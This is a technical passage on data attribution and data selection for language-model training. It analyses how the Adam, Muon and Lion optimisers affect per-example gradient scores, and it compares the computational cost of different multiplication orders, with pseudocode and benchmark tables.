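| 10 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.960 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 1 |

For this example, the linearised score is 34% too large at step 10, but the error falls to 0.6% by step 1,000. Keeping the correction would be no better in the early steps. At step 2 it even gives the score the wrong sign, because a straight line approximates $1/\sqrt{x}$ poorly when the new square makes up half of the average. The early error also appears in a test by Ding and colleagues, where the linearised scores had a correlation of only 0.75 with the unexpanded ones over the first ten steps.

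Step 1 needs special treatment because no old average exists. A program that uses $v_0 = 0$ divides by $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. If a typical gradient entry is around $10^{-4}$, the first step counts about 100,000 times as much as a later one, and the final ranking mostly reflects which examples were in the first batch. The simplest fix is to skip step 1.

The choice of $\beta_2$ also matters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 0.95 is as typical as 0.999. With 0.95, the weight $c_v$ never falls below 0.05, and the linearised score for a gradient of 3 stays 18% too large for the whole run.

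### Adam squares the batch average

The factor labelled exact in the table is exact only for the fixed-state game. Adam, as Kingma and Ba define it, squares the average gradient of the batch. *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (2025) calls this average-then-square and distinguishes it from a variant that squares each example's gradient before averaging. The fixed-state formula squares a single example's gradient and adds the result to an average of squared batch gradients.

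If the gradients in a batch of $B$ examples are mostly independent noise, the batch average is smaller than a single gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{B}$, so $g_i^2$ is about $B$ times as large as $\hat v_{t-1}$. An ordinary example then looks like an outlier. With 1,000 examples per batch, the fixed-state formula would shrink an ordinary example's gradient by 38% even at step 1,000. In the real step, the example supplies a thousandth of the batch gradient and hardly changes the denominator. So for large batches, dropping the variance correction brings the score closer to what Adam does, and close agreement with the unexpanded formula does not necessarily mean the score is accurate.

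We can also work out the effect of an example on the denominator correctly. If $G_t$ changes slightly, its square changes by $2G_t$ times that amount. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* uses this to differentiate a real AdamW step with respect to one example's share of the batch. In the notation used here, with $\epsilon$ ignored, the example's part of the update is

$$\eta_t\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}} \left( c_g \;-\; c_v\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\, \frac{G_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}} \right) \frac{g_i}{B}.$$

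The variance correction remains, and it is linear in $g_i$. The derivation by Ding and colleagues loses it because the square of a single example's gradient has no linear part. The coefficient of $g_i$ is a fixed number for each parameter, so once a program has computed the batch gradient, it can build the coefficient into the matrix $M$ without extra work per example.

The correction matters when $c_v$ is not much smaller than $c_g$. With the default settings, $c_v / c_g$ is 0.65 at step 10 but 0.01 late in a run, when the correction changes little unless the batch gradient is unusually large. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the ratio settles at 0.5. At step 1 the two parts in the bracket cancel exactly. Adam's first step has the same length however large the gradient is, so slightly raising or lowering one example's share does not change it.

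That first step also shows a limit of the derivative, which gives every example in the batch a score of zero even though the whole step may have lowered the query loss considerably. The derivative predicts the effect of a small change in one example's weight, which differs from that example's fair share of the step. It may also poorly predict the effect of removing an example from a small batch, because removal is not a small change there.

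Implementers should use the formula in the paper's pseudocode, because the condensed version in the appendix omits the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$. Without them, the first part would be ten times too large and the variance correction a thousand times too large.

### Does the paper's diagnostic measure the right thing?

Ding and colleagues defend dropping the terms by measuring $u = \hat m / (\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon)$ during training. They find that its median soon falls to around 0.01. Since they regard the approximation as a linearisation in $u$, they conclude that the higher-order terms are negligible.

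But the derivation expands the denominator in $c_v\, g_i^2$, and $u$ plays no part in that. Compared with the gradient term they accompany, the dropped products have the relative sizes

$$\frac{c_v}{2} \left(\frac{g_i}{D}\right)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{c_v}{2}\, \frac{c_h}{c_g}\, \frac{m_{t-1}}{D}\, \frac{g_i}{D}.$$

Both depend on how large the example's own gradient is compared with $D$. The product that contains the momentum shrinks when $u$ is small, but the cubic one does not. Kingma and Ba call $\hat m / \sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is small whenever successive gradients cancel out, even if each one is large.

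Suppose the batch gradient of a parameter alternates between 1 and −1. Then $\hat m$ stays at about 0.05 in magnitude and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ at about 1, so $u$ is small. Even so, if an example with a gradient of 30 appears at step 1,000, the cubic product is 71% as large as the gradient term. At step 100,000 it would still be 45% as large, because $c_v$ never falls below 0.001.

The median is also a poor summary, since a few parameters with large entries can dominate an inner product. A more direct check would compute $c_v (g_i/D)^2$ for a few dozen examples and look at the parameters that contribute most to their scores. This requires forming those examples' gradients, which is practical for a small sample.

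The linearised score may still be accurate in practice. After the early steps, the weight $c_v$ on the new squared gradient is tiny, and that alone makes the dropped terms small for most parameters. A small $u$ adds little to this argument.

### Parameters with rare gradients

The linearised score fails most clearly for parameters that seldom receive a gradient, and this can happen at any point in a run. One example is the embedding of a rare token in a model with separate input and output tables. If the token first appears at step 5,000, the embedding's old average is zero, so $D$ equals $\epsilon$. Kingma and Ba's bound shows that Adam moves such a parameter by at most $\eta_t (1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, or about $3.2\,\eta_t$ with the default settings. The linearised score instead divides the gradient by $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

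This affects a score only if the query contains the same token, because otherwise the query's gradient for that embedding is zero. But that will often be the case when a developer wants to know where a model learned an unusual name. The first document with the name would get a very large positive or negative score from that one row of the embedding table.

Using the updated average $\hat v_t$ in the denominator fixes this. Adam's real step is

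$$w_t - w_{t+1} \;=\; \eta_t\; \frac{c_h\, m_{t-1} + \frac{c_g}{B} \sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

apart from weight decay. The numerator is already a sum over examples, so the shares $\eta_t\, c_g\, g_i / \big(B\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)\big)$ and the history term add up to the step exactly, with no expansion. For the rare token, the shares cannot exceed the real movement when one document supplies the whole gradient. The method even works at step 1.

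This score divides the actual update among the examples in the batch. Its value differs from the effect of removing an example, because removal would also change the denominator, which contains the squared gradient of the whole batch. With the default $\beta_2$, the difference is usually small at later steps.

### The corrected training step

The following pseudocode replaces the part of the earlier procedure that runs at each layer. `v` is the optimiser's stored average of squared gradients before the step, and `t` counts steps from 1.

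```
at each layer, as soon as the B[i] are ready:
    grad = (sum of B[i].T @ A[i] over the training examples) / batch_size
    v_new = beta2 * v + (1 - beta2) * grad**2
    D = sqrt(v_new / (1 - beta2**t)) + eps
    M = (B[query].T @ A[query]) / D
    for each training example i:
        score[i] += sum(B[i] * (A[i] @ M.T))

c_g = (1 - beta1) / (1 - beta1**t)
total[i] += learning_rate * c_g / batch_size * score[i]
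```

Setting `c_g` to 1 credits each example with its gradient's full weight at once, as discussed above.

The division by `1 - beta2**t` is easy to forget, because optimisers usually store the uncorrected average. After ten steps, the square root of the uncorrected average is a tenth of what it should be, which makes the scores ten times too large and favours documents from the start of the run. The constant `eps` belongs outside the square root. Inside it, the default of $10^{-8}$ would make the denominator at least $10^{-4}$, which can exceed the real gradients.

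For biases and normalisation layers, the program only has to divide the query's gradient by `D` before taking the inner products described earlier. For token embeddings, each token of a training example contributes the inner product of its output gradient with that token's row of `M`. If the model uses one table for input and output, `M` should contain the query's complete gradient for the table. The score then includes the cross terms that a layer-by-layer program misses, but the program has to keep the output layer's activations and output gradients in memory until the backward pass reaches the embeddings.

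Gradient clipping complicates the procedure. Many training programs shrink the whole batch gradient if its norm exceeds a limit, as *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* does when fine-tuning Llama 3.2. Adam therefore receives a smaller gradient than the one computed at the layer, and the program can compute the shrinking factor only after the backward pass has finished. It can keep all the activations and output gradients until then, or it can use the old average $\hat v_{t-1}$, multiply the scores by the factor at the end and leave out parameters whose average is close to zero. The same problem arises when several processors each hold part of the batch, since none of them has the full batch gradient during the backward pass.

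With the updated average, a simple test can catch mistakes. The examples' scores for one step, plus the history term and the weight-decay term $\eta_t \lambda\, g_q \cdot w_t$ (where $\lambda$ is the decay rate), should equal $g_q \cdot (w_t - w_{t+1})$ up to rounding. The test has to use the real `c_g` and cover every parameter the optimiser updates.

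## Other approximations of the optimiser, including Muon

Methods that choose training data during a run also have to account for the optimiser, and their approximations can also be used for attribution. Some of these approximations cover Muon, an optimiser for which the Adam correction doesn't work.

### Freezing AdamW and Muon

*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) selects pretraining data for runs with AdamW or Muon. It scores each candidate example by the inner product of the example's rescaled gradient with the query gradient, minus an overlap penalty like the one in GREATS. For AdamW, it freezes the denominator at its value before the step and drops the history term, leaving the gradient term of the linearised Adam score.

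Muon needs a different treatment because it works on whole weight matrices. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are these amounts. Muon keeps a running average of each weight matrix's gradients. Before every step, it sets all the singular values of this momentum matrix to about 1 and leaves the directions alone. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

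The weights therefore move as far in directions where the gradients are weak as in directions where they are strong.

Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides the momentum matrix by its norm to get $X$, and then repeats

$$X \;\leftarrow\; \big(a I + b\, X X^\top + c\, (X X^\top)^2\big)\, X$$

five times, usually with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. The bracket is a matrix that multiplies $X$ from the left. *OPUS* computes it once per step from a momentum matrix that is available before the selection, calls it $S$, and uses the same $S$ for every candidate. If $\mu$ is the momentum constant, a candidate with gradient $g_i$ then contributes $\eta_t (1 - \mu^2)\, S g_i$ to the step, up to the averaging over the batch. With $\mu = 0.95$, about a tenth of the gradient's weight acts immediately, much as with Adam.

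This $S$ represents one round of the iteration, while the training runs use five. If the singular values of $X$ are about 1 and 0.01, one round multiplies them by 0.70 and 3.44, but five rounds multiply them by 0.70 and 70. The frozen matrix therefore gives the weak direction about a twentieth of the weight it should have. The printed formula also omits the division by the momentum's norm. This doesn't matter within one layer at one step, but in the sum over layers it gives too much weight to layers with large gradients, because the size of a Muon step doesn't depend on gradient size.

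Both problems are easy to fix, especially for attribution, because the program has access to the batch and can use the momentum matrix that produced the step. In the following pseudocode, `q` is that matrix.

```
at each layer that Muon trains:
    X = q / norm(q)
    S = identity / norm(q)
    repeat 5 times:
        Y = X @ X.T
        P = a * identity + b * Y + c * (Y @ Y)
        X = P @ X
        S = P @ S
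    M = S @ (B[query].T @ A[query])
    for each training example i:
        score[i] += layer_rate * sum(B[i] * (A[i] @ M.T))
```

At the end of the iteration, `S @ q` equals `X`, the direction of the real step. Since `q` is a sum over examples plus older momentum, the examples' shares and the history term add up to the step, apart from weight decay and rounding. $S$ is symmetric, so the program can apply it once to the query's gradient instead of to every training gradient. If the matrix has more rows than columns, running the iteration on its transpose takes less computation, and $S$ then multiplies from the right.

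The factor `layer_rate` is the layer's learning rate times $(1 - \mu^2)$, divided by the batch size. It must be set for each layer because Muon runs normally use AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation layers. In the GPT-2 XL run of *OPUS*, the learning rate was 0.002 for AdamW and 0.01 for Muon, with a further adjustment for the shape of each matrix. Summing the layers' scores without this factor would give the AdamW and Muon layers the wrong relative weights.

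As with Adam, an example's share of the step can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose an example contributed a little to the upper left entry of the momentum matrix above, which has singular values 2 and 1. Removing the example lowers the 2 slightly, but Muon still sets that singular value to 1, so the step doesn't change. The frozen matrix still gives the example a share, because it divides up the existing step without accounting for how $S$ would have changed.

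### CountSketch

To save memory, *OPUS* compresses the rescaled gradients with CountSketch. CountSketch multiplies each coordinate by a random sign and adds it to a random slot of a short vector, as GraSS does.

Take $g = (3, 1, 2, 0)$ and $h = (1, 2, 0, 1)$, whose inner product is 5. Coordinates 1 and 3 go to the first slot and coordinates 2 and 4 to the second, and only coordinate 3 has a minus sign. The sketches are

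$$(3 - 2,\; 1 + 0) = (1, 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 - 0,\; 2 + 1) = (1, 3),$$

with an inner product of 4. The error comes from coordinates that share a slot. With other signs for coordinates 3 and 4 the result would be 2, 6 or 8, and the average of the four possibilities is 5, the correct value. More slots mean fewer collisions. *OPUS* uses 8,192, which shortens the largest gradient matrix in GPT-2 XL, with about 10 million entries, by a factor of 1,250. The typical error is about 1/90 of the product of the two norms.

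A diagonal preconditioner such as AdamW's fits well into this procedure because it scales each coordinate separately, so the program never has to hold the whole rescaled gradient. For example, if Adam's scaling for coordinate 3 is 0.5, the program adds $-1$ to the first slot instead of $-2$. A dense preconditioner mixes the coordinates, so every entry of the rescaled gradient depends on many entries of the original. According to *OPUS*, the work per example for a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs is therefore proportional to $d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}$ for AdamW, but to $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$, the size of a full matrix, for Muon.

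These costs look wrong for the preconditioners in question. For AdamW, the program still has to visit all $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$ coordinates, even if it stores none of them. A faster sketch exists for a plain outer product $b a^\top$, where one can hash the rows and columns separately, but Adam's separate scaling for every weight prevents this just as it prevents the ordinary ghost dot-product. Muon's frozen matrix, on the other hand, leaves the outer product intact:

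$$S\,(b\, a^\top) = (S b)\, a^\top .$$

The program can multiply the output gradients by $S$ and continue as if there were no preconditioner. This takes about as much computation as passing each token through one more $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{out}}$ layer, and it works with both ghost dot-products and sketches.

The experiments don't settle the matter. As the paper describes its projection, the program forms each example's full gradient matrix for a layer before sketching it, with either optimiser. The paper also says that random projection was off in these runs unless stated otherwise.

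The sketch is unnecessary for attribution with a few queries, because scaling the query gives the exact inner product. Sketches are more useful for comparing candidates with each other, which the overlap penalty requires, or for storing gradients until later queries arrive.

### Factored second moments in PRISM

PRISM, the method of Tang and colleagues for picking representatives of a batch, has no query to scale. It needs the inner product of every pair of training examples. Tang and colleagues therefore replace Adam's table of scalings with a product of one factor $r_j$ for each output and one factor $c_k$ for each input. For two examples with activations $a, a'$ and output gradients $b, b'$, the sum then splits as before:

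$$\sum_{j,k} r_j c_k\, (b_j a_k)(b'_j a'_k) \;=\; \Big(\sum_j r_j\, b_j b'_j\Big)\Big(\sum_k c_k\, a_k a'_k\Big).$$

In practice the program multiplies the output gradients by $\sqrt{r_j}$ and the activations by $\sqrt{c_k}$, and then runs the ordinary ghost dot-product.

The factors can describe an output or an input whose gradients are large throughout, but not a single weight that differs from the rest of its row and column. The earlier example of Adam's scaling, with denominators

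$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

is a case where factoring loses everything. Both rows have the same average squared gradient, and so do both columns, so all four weights get the same scaling. The factored score is then a multiple of the unscaled inner product, 8, while the correct scaling gave 6.

Tang and colleagues compared the factored inner products with those that use AdamW's full scaling, using real gradients from Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the part of the network, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 for unscaled inner products. Removing the scaling also made selection worse, lowering Llama's accuracy on the hard reasoning tasks by 1.5 points and Mistral-7B's score on the multilingual questions by 2 points. However, all the fine-tuning experiments used LoRA with rank 8, so each trained matrix had only eight rows or columns.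 A full weight matrix has far more room for patterns that two lists of factors can't capture.

The formula for the factors may also contain a mistake. As printed, $r_j$ and $c_k$ are each one over the square root of an average squared gradient. If all the gradients in a layer were ten times smaller, Adam's scaling would be ten times larger, but the product $r_j c_k$ would be a hundred times larger. Layers with small gradients would count too much in the total. Correlations for separate parts of the network would not reveal this error, because a constant factor doesn't change a ranking. Multiplying the product by the square root of the layer's overall average squared gradient would correct the scale.

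The exact scaling from the previous section is better for computing scores against a query. Factoring is worth its loss of accuracy when computing the whole Gram matrix, for instance to correct for overlap within a batch.

### Which scores tell examples apart?

Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) ask in *OptiSelect* which optimiser's scaling best distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. If the candidates' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the program keeps the better half, the average score of the kept examples is about $0.8\sigma$ above the pool's average. If the scores also correctly predict the fall in loss, each step reduces the loss by that much more than it would with randomly chosen examples. Selection therefore gains little when all candidates have nearly the same score.

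Fan and colleagues argue that this happens with Lion, which moves every parameter by the same distance, in a direction set by the sign of a mixture of 90% momentum and 10% new gradient. If a parameter's momentum is 0.5, a candidate flips the sign only if its own gradient is below −4.5. Most candidates flip hardly any signs, so they appear to cause almost the same step. Fan and colleagues bound the variance of the scores by a multiple of $8e^{-\kappa^2/2}$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the momentum dominates. This factor is 0.09 for $\kappa = 3$ and 0.00003 for $\kappa = 5$.

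But the momentum may not dominate this strongly. By the paper's approximation, $\kappa = 3$ requires the average gradient of every parameter that matters to the query to be at least half as large as the spread between examples. That seems unlikely for single texts, whose gradients are mostly noise. Fan and colleagues note that the 90% weight on momentum does not guarantee the condition.

The argument about Muon concerns gradients that, as in the example above, only change how much the momentum stretches, without turning the resulting update. Such gradients have no first-order effect on an ideal Muon step. Fan and colleagues call these changes radial and prove that two candidates differing only radially get the same score. Radial changes make up about half of all possible directions for a square matrix, but only an eighth for a 3,072 by 768 matrix. Non-radial differences can still change the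 scores, and the paper gives an example in which Muon's scores vary more than plain SGD's.

The paper proves that scores for AdamW and Sophia, an optimiser that divides by an estimate of the loss's curvature, have a larger variance than SGD scores. This comparison is of limited use because rescaling the scores can increase their variance without changing their ranking. If typical gradient entries are around $10^{-4}$, dividing by them makes all the scores, and their standard deviation, about 10,000 times larger. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that useful selection also requires the ranking to be right, and that their theorem compares selection with random choice for one optimiser at a time.

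### Experiments with five optimisers

Fan and colleagues pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 4.2 billion tokens of filtered web text, and models with 720 million parameters on 14 billion. In the runs with selection, they scored twice as many sequences at each step as they trained on. The queries were 4,096 sequences of questions with correct answers from five benchmarks, and they recomputed the queries' gradient every 1,000 steps. AdEMAMix is a variant of AdamW with a second, slower momentum, and D-Muon is a version of Muon. The table shows how much selection lowered the loss on correct answers to held-out questions.

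| Optimiser | 124M model | 720M model |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

These gains are for equal numbers of training steps. Selection reads twice as many tokens, and when Fan and colleagues compared runs that had read the same number of tokens, ordinary training did better with all five optimisers.

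The results match the theory only partly, though the group considers the match close. Sophia should have benefited as AdamW did, but its gain was closer to Lion's. D-Muon's loss improved less than AdamW's, but its average accuracy on the five benchmarks at 720M rose more, from 55.0% to 56.4%, compared with 54.7% to 55.8% for AdamW. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

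More importantly, the experiments didn't use the scores that the theorems describe. For Lion, the program multiplied each entry of a candidate's gradient by the sign of the momentum. Suppose the momentum, the candidate's gradient and the query's gradient are all −1 for some parameter. The candidate pushes the parameter in the direction that helps the query, so its contribution should be positive, but the formula gives $(-1)(-1)(-1) = -1$. The formula reverses the sign of the contribution from every parameter with negative momentum, which would ruin the scores even if Lion's updates distinguished the candidates perfectly.

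For D-Muon, the program multiplied gradients from the right by a frozen matrix that it refreshed every ten steps. Fan and colleagues state that this version keeps the radial changes, so their theorem about Muon doesn't apply to it. It also leaves out the parameters that AdamW trains, such as the embeddings.

In the most surprising experiment, Fan and colleagues trained with AdamW or D-Muon and compared scores computed with each optimiser's scaling. AdamW's scaling selected the best data in both cases. When they trained with D-Muon, its lead was clear, and even plain SGD scores selected better data than Muon's own.

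### Choosing data and explaining a run

This result seems to contradict the premise of *OPUS* and the Adam correction that scores should match the training optimiser. Part of the conflict may come from the rough Muon score. We can't tell from the experiment how a more accurate score, such as the five-round version above, would have performed.

AdamW's scaling may not be the best way to explain a Muon run, even if it is the best way to select data for Muon. Selection succeeds if the model is better at the end of training, thousands of steps later, so a score can select well by favouring informative text even if it predicts the next step badly. AdamW's scaling emphasises parameters that usually have small gradients, and Fan and colleagues suggest that it favours examples with unusually large gradients in those parameters. Such examples may teach the model something uncommon, whichever optimiser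 is used.

An explanation has to describe the steps that the run took. If Muon discarded most of an example's gradient, a large AdamW score for that example describes the step wrongly, even if the text is good. An explanation can also correctly give many examples the same score, although a selector can't work with ties. For instance, if removing any one of a hundred examples would have left a Lion step unchanged, each of them should have a removal score of zero.

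Data selection can also use shortcuts that would spoil attribution scores. *OPUS* scores only 512 tokens of each sequence, although its GPT-2 Large run trains on sequences of 24,576 tokens. This may be enough to recognise a good document, but a developer looking for the source of a harmful answer can't ignore 98% of the text. Refreshing the query gradient every 1,000 steps worked almost as well for selection as refreshing it every 500, but an in-run score requires the gradient at the step it describes.

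Someone who wants to explain a Muon run should therefore start with Muon's own update. For choosing data, AdamW's scaling is worth trying even when the model is trained with Muon, though this requires keeping a running average of squared gradients, which Muon doesn't need.

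## Choosing the order of multiplication and measuring the overhead

At a linear layer, the inner product of two texts' gradients depends on four matrices: the activations and output gradients of each text. These matrices can be multiplied in several orders that give the same result apart from rounding, but one order can take a hundred times as much arithmetic as another.

### Three orders

For a layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs, and texts of $T$ tokens, the ghost dot-product compares every token of one text with every token of the other, which gives two $T$-by-$T$ tables. Alternatively, the program can form each training example's gradient for this one layer, take its inner product with the query's gradient, and discard it before moving to the next layer. It can also form only the query's gradient $G_q$ and compute $\sum_t b_t \cdot (G_q a_t)$ over the training example's tokens,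 as the Adam correction does with a scaled $G_q$.

The table gives the number of operations for one training example when $m$ queries each need their own score. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, and the counts omit small terms.

| Order | Operations | Temporary memory, in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| $T$-by-$T$ tables | $2mT^2(d_1 + d_2)$ | $2T^2$ for each pair |
| Form each gradient | $2Td_1d_2 + 2md_1d_2$ | $d_1d_2$ for each training example and each query |
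| Query gradient first | $2mTd_1d_2$ | $d_1d_2$ for each query, and $T$ times the smaller of $d_1$ and $d_2$ for each pair |

Both orders that use the query's gradient also have to compute it, which takes $2Td_1d_2$ operations per query. They do this only once per step for the whole batch.

If the first multiplication uses the query gradient $G_q$, the program can multiply it with either the activations, which produces a $T$-by-$d_2$ matrix, or the output gradients, which produces a $T$-by-$d_1$ matrix. Both give the same score, so the program should start with the one that produces the smaller matrix.

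### GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens

GPT-2 small has linear layers of several sizes. The table compares two of them for one query and texts of 1,024 tokens. The memory figures cover one training example and leave out the query's gradient, which the whole batch shares.

| Order | 768 × 3,072 layer | 768 × 768 layer |
|---|---|---|
| $T$-by-$T$ tables | 8.1 billion operations, 2.10 million numbers | 3.2 billion, 2.10 million |
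| Form each gradient | 4.8 billion, 2.36 million | 1.2 billion, 0.59 million |
| Query gradient first | 4.8 billion, 0.79 million | 1.2 billion, 0.79 million |

Wang and colleagues choose between $T$-by-$T$ tables and full gradients by comparing $2T^2$ with $d_1d_2$. This rule selects the tables for the larger layer, where they save 11% of the memory, and full gradients for the smaller one. But it is based only on memory, and on the larger layer the tables take two thirds more arithmetic than forming the gradient.

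The tables need less arithmetic only if $T$ is below $d_1d_2/(d_1+d_2)$, which is 614 tokens for the larger layer and 384 for the smaller one. The memory rule selects the tables up to 1,086 and 543 tokens, respectively. Between the two thresholds for each layer, a program that follows the memory rule saves a few megabytes but takes longer.

The output layer is the main exception. It has 768 inputs and 50,257 outputs, so one example's gradient takes 154 MB in 32-bit numbers, and sixteen of them take 2.5 GB. A pair of tables takes 8.4 MB. Multiplying by the query gradient first also avoids these large per-example gradients, and at this length it needs less arithmetic than using the tables.

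### Gradients that training needs anyway

Ordinary training performs three multiplications of equal size at each linear layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Together they take 14.5 billion operations per text on the 768 × 3,072 layer. Scoring with $T$-by-$T$ tables adds 56% to that total, and multiplying by the query gradient first adds 33%.

Forming each gradient adds almost nothing, because the gradients of the examples sum to the batch gradient that training has to compute anyway. The program does the same multiplications but keeps the examples apart until it has scored them:

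```
at each layer, as soon as the B[i] are ready:
    g_query = B[query].T @ A[query]
    grad[layer] = 0
    for each training example i:
        g = B[i].T @ A[i]
        score[i] += sum(g * g_query)
        grad[layer] += g
```

The only additional work per example is the inner product and the running sum, which take about 7 million operations, or 0.05% of what the layer already takes. In practice the slowdown is larger, because the program has to write every gradient to memory and read it back, and because graphics processors handle one large multiplication more efficiently than sixteen small ones.

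The importance of memory traffic depends on text length. At 1,024 tokens, each entry of the gradient takes about 2,000 operations to compute, so writing it to memory is a small part of the work. At 20 tokens, each entry takes only 40 operations, and the $T$-by-$T$ tables take far less work than the gradient. The ghost dot-product is therefore well suited to short texts and to networks that process each example as a single vector.

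For Adam, the scaling of the query's gradient depends on the whole batch gradient, so the program must keep all sixteen of the layer's gradients until it has added them up. This takes 151 MB for the 768 × 3,072 layer. It would take 2.5 GB for the output layer, so there it makes more sense to compute the batch gradient in the usual way and then start the multiplication with the scaled query gradient.

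### Many queries

Suppose there are 100 queries, each with its own score. On the 768 × 3,072 layer, the $T$-by-$T$ tables take 805 billion operations per training example, and multiplying by the query gradients first takes 483 billion. Forming the training gradient first takes 5.3 billion, because each query then needs only one inner product with it.

If only the total over the queries matters, the program can add up the query gradients and treat the sum as one query, which makes $m$ equal to 1 for both orders that use it. This does not help with the $T$-by-$T$ tables, which still have to cover every pair of texts.

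### Benchmarks

*Dr. Post-Training* compares the three orders for a method that chooses which examples to learn from at each training step. The method averages the gradients of a few target examples, which serve as queries, and scores the training examples against that average. The table shows the time per step, in milliseconds, to score eight training texts on an A40 GPU. The last column shows the time for an approximation that projects each layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers before comparing, much as LoGra does.

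| Model | Tokens | Queries | Form each gradient | $T$-by-$T$ tables | Query gradient first | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 512 | 1 | 56 | 29 | 40 | 29 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 512 | 8 | 80 | 182 | 70 | 29 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 2,048 | 1 | 153 | 356 | 122 | 47 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 8,192 | 1 | 575 | 5,950 | 463 | 162 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 1 | 414 | 73 | 251 | 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 8 | 587 | 508 | 429 | 40 |
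| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,048 | 1 | 1,128 | 1,001 | 961 | 106 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 | 1 | 4,091 | 18,777 | 3,880 | 412 |

Using the tables is the fastest exact order of multiplication for short texts and a single query, especially on the larger model, whose layers are wider. By 2,048 tokens, multiplying by the query gradient first is faster on both models, and at 8,192 tokens using the tables takes 5 to 13 times as long.

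These timings probably make forming each gradient look worse than it is. *Dr. Post-Training* counts all the time spent forming the gradients as overhead, even though its pseudocode reuses them for the update. The benchmark also leaves out the case of many queries with separate scores, where forming the gradients has its largest advantage.

Compressed scores were as good as exact ones in some uses. When the method added up the scores over all layers before choosing examples, as an attribution score does, compression lowered the result on multilingual questions from 13.7% to 12.8%, a difference within the noise. But when the method chose examples separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, compression lowered the result from 42.2% to 29.0%.

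Another way to save time is to score only some of the layers. In four fine-tuning experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, *Dr. Post-Training* found that a single feed-forward layer in the first or second block produced scores 22 to 38 times as large as the next largest type of layer in that block, and largely determined the ranking by total score. Scores from the query and key layers in attention ranked the examples quite differently, with an average rank correlation of at most 0.22 with the total. Skipping those layers might hardly change the total ranking, but skipping the dominant layer would change it completely. The experiments used plain inner products, and Adam's scaling could make the layers' contributions more equal, so it is safer to measure each layer's share of the scores that will be used before skipping any.

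### One pass or two

An attribution program can finish each layer before moving on to the next, since every example in the batch contributes to the update. A selection method can't, because the choice of which examples to train on depends on scores from all the layers.

GREATS solves this with two passes, scoring all the examples in the first and training on the selected ones in the second. *Dr. Post-Training* instead keeps every layer's activations and output gradients until it has selected the examples, then builds the update from these stored values. This hardly raises peak memory, because memory use peaks at the end of the forward pass, when training has already saved each layer's input and output. During the backward pass, each output gradient can replace the saved output used to compute it, since the two are the same size and the output is no longer needed.

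The times per step below are for eight texts of 512 tokens and one query on the A40. Both selection methods used $T$-by-$T$ tables and trained on the best four texts.

| Model | Ordinary training | Selection in one pass | Selection in two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 260 ms | 307 ms (+18%) | 416 ms (+60%) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 493 ms | 533 ms (+8%) | 706 ms (+43%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,397 ms | 1,382 ms (−1%) | 1,859 ms (+33%) |

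For Llama, scoring took 85 ms, but dropping half the texts from the update more than offset this by cutting the time for the weight gradients from 338 to 136 ms. Attribution trains on all eight texts, so it doesn't get this saving. If we add back the time for the missing weight gradients, the overhead is roughly 13% for Llama, 15% for TinyLlama and 20% for SmolLM2. Most of this probably comes from the query, since adding one text to a batch of eight adds 12.5% to the forward pass and to most of the backward pass.

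The overhead is larger for small batches. With two texts of 1,024 tokens, selection in one pass took 21% to 47% longer than ordinary training, even though it trained on only one of the two.

### LoRA and activation checkpointing

LoRA trains two thin matrices at each layer, and their gradients have the same structure as those of an ordinary linear layer, so the three orders still work, but the relative amounts of arithmetic they need change. With rank 8 and 768 inputs, the gradient of the first matrix has only 6,144 entries. Forming it for a text of 1,024 tokens takes 13 million operations, while the $T$-by-$T$ tables take 1.6 billion. The tables need less arithmetic only for texts with fewer tokens than the rank, so there is rarely a reason to use them with LoRA. *Dr. Post-Training* puts the query gradient first for LoRA.

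Activation checkpointing saves memory during training by discarding most activations in the forward pass and recomputing them, one segment of the network at a time, when the backward pass needs them. It is unrelated to the checkpoints in TracIn, which are saved copies of the parameters. Activation checkpointing suits attribution well because a layer's activations and output gradients are available together for long enough to compute that layer's contribution to the score.

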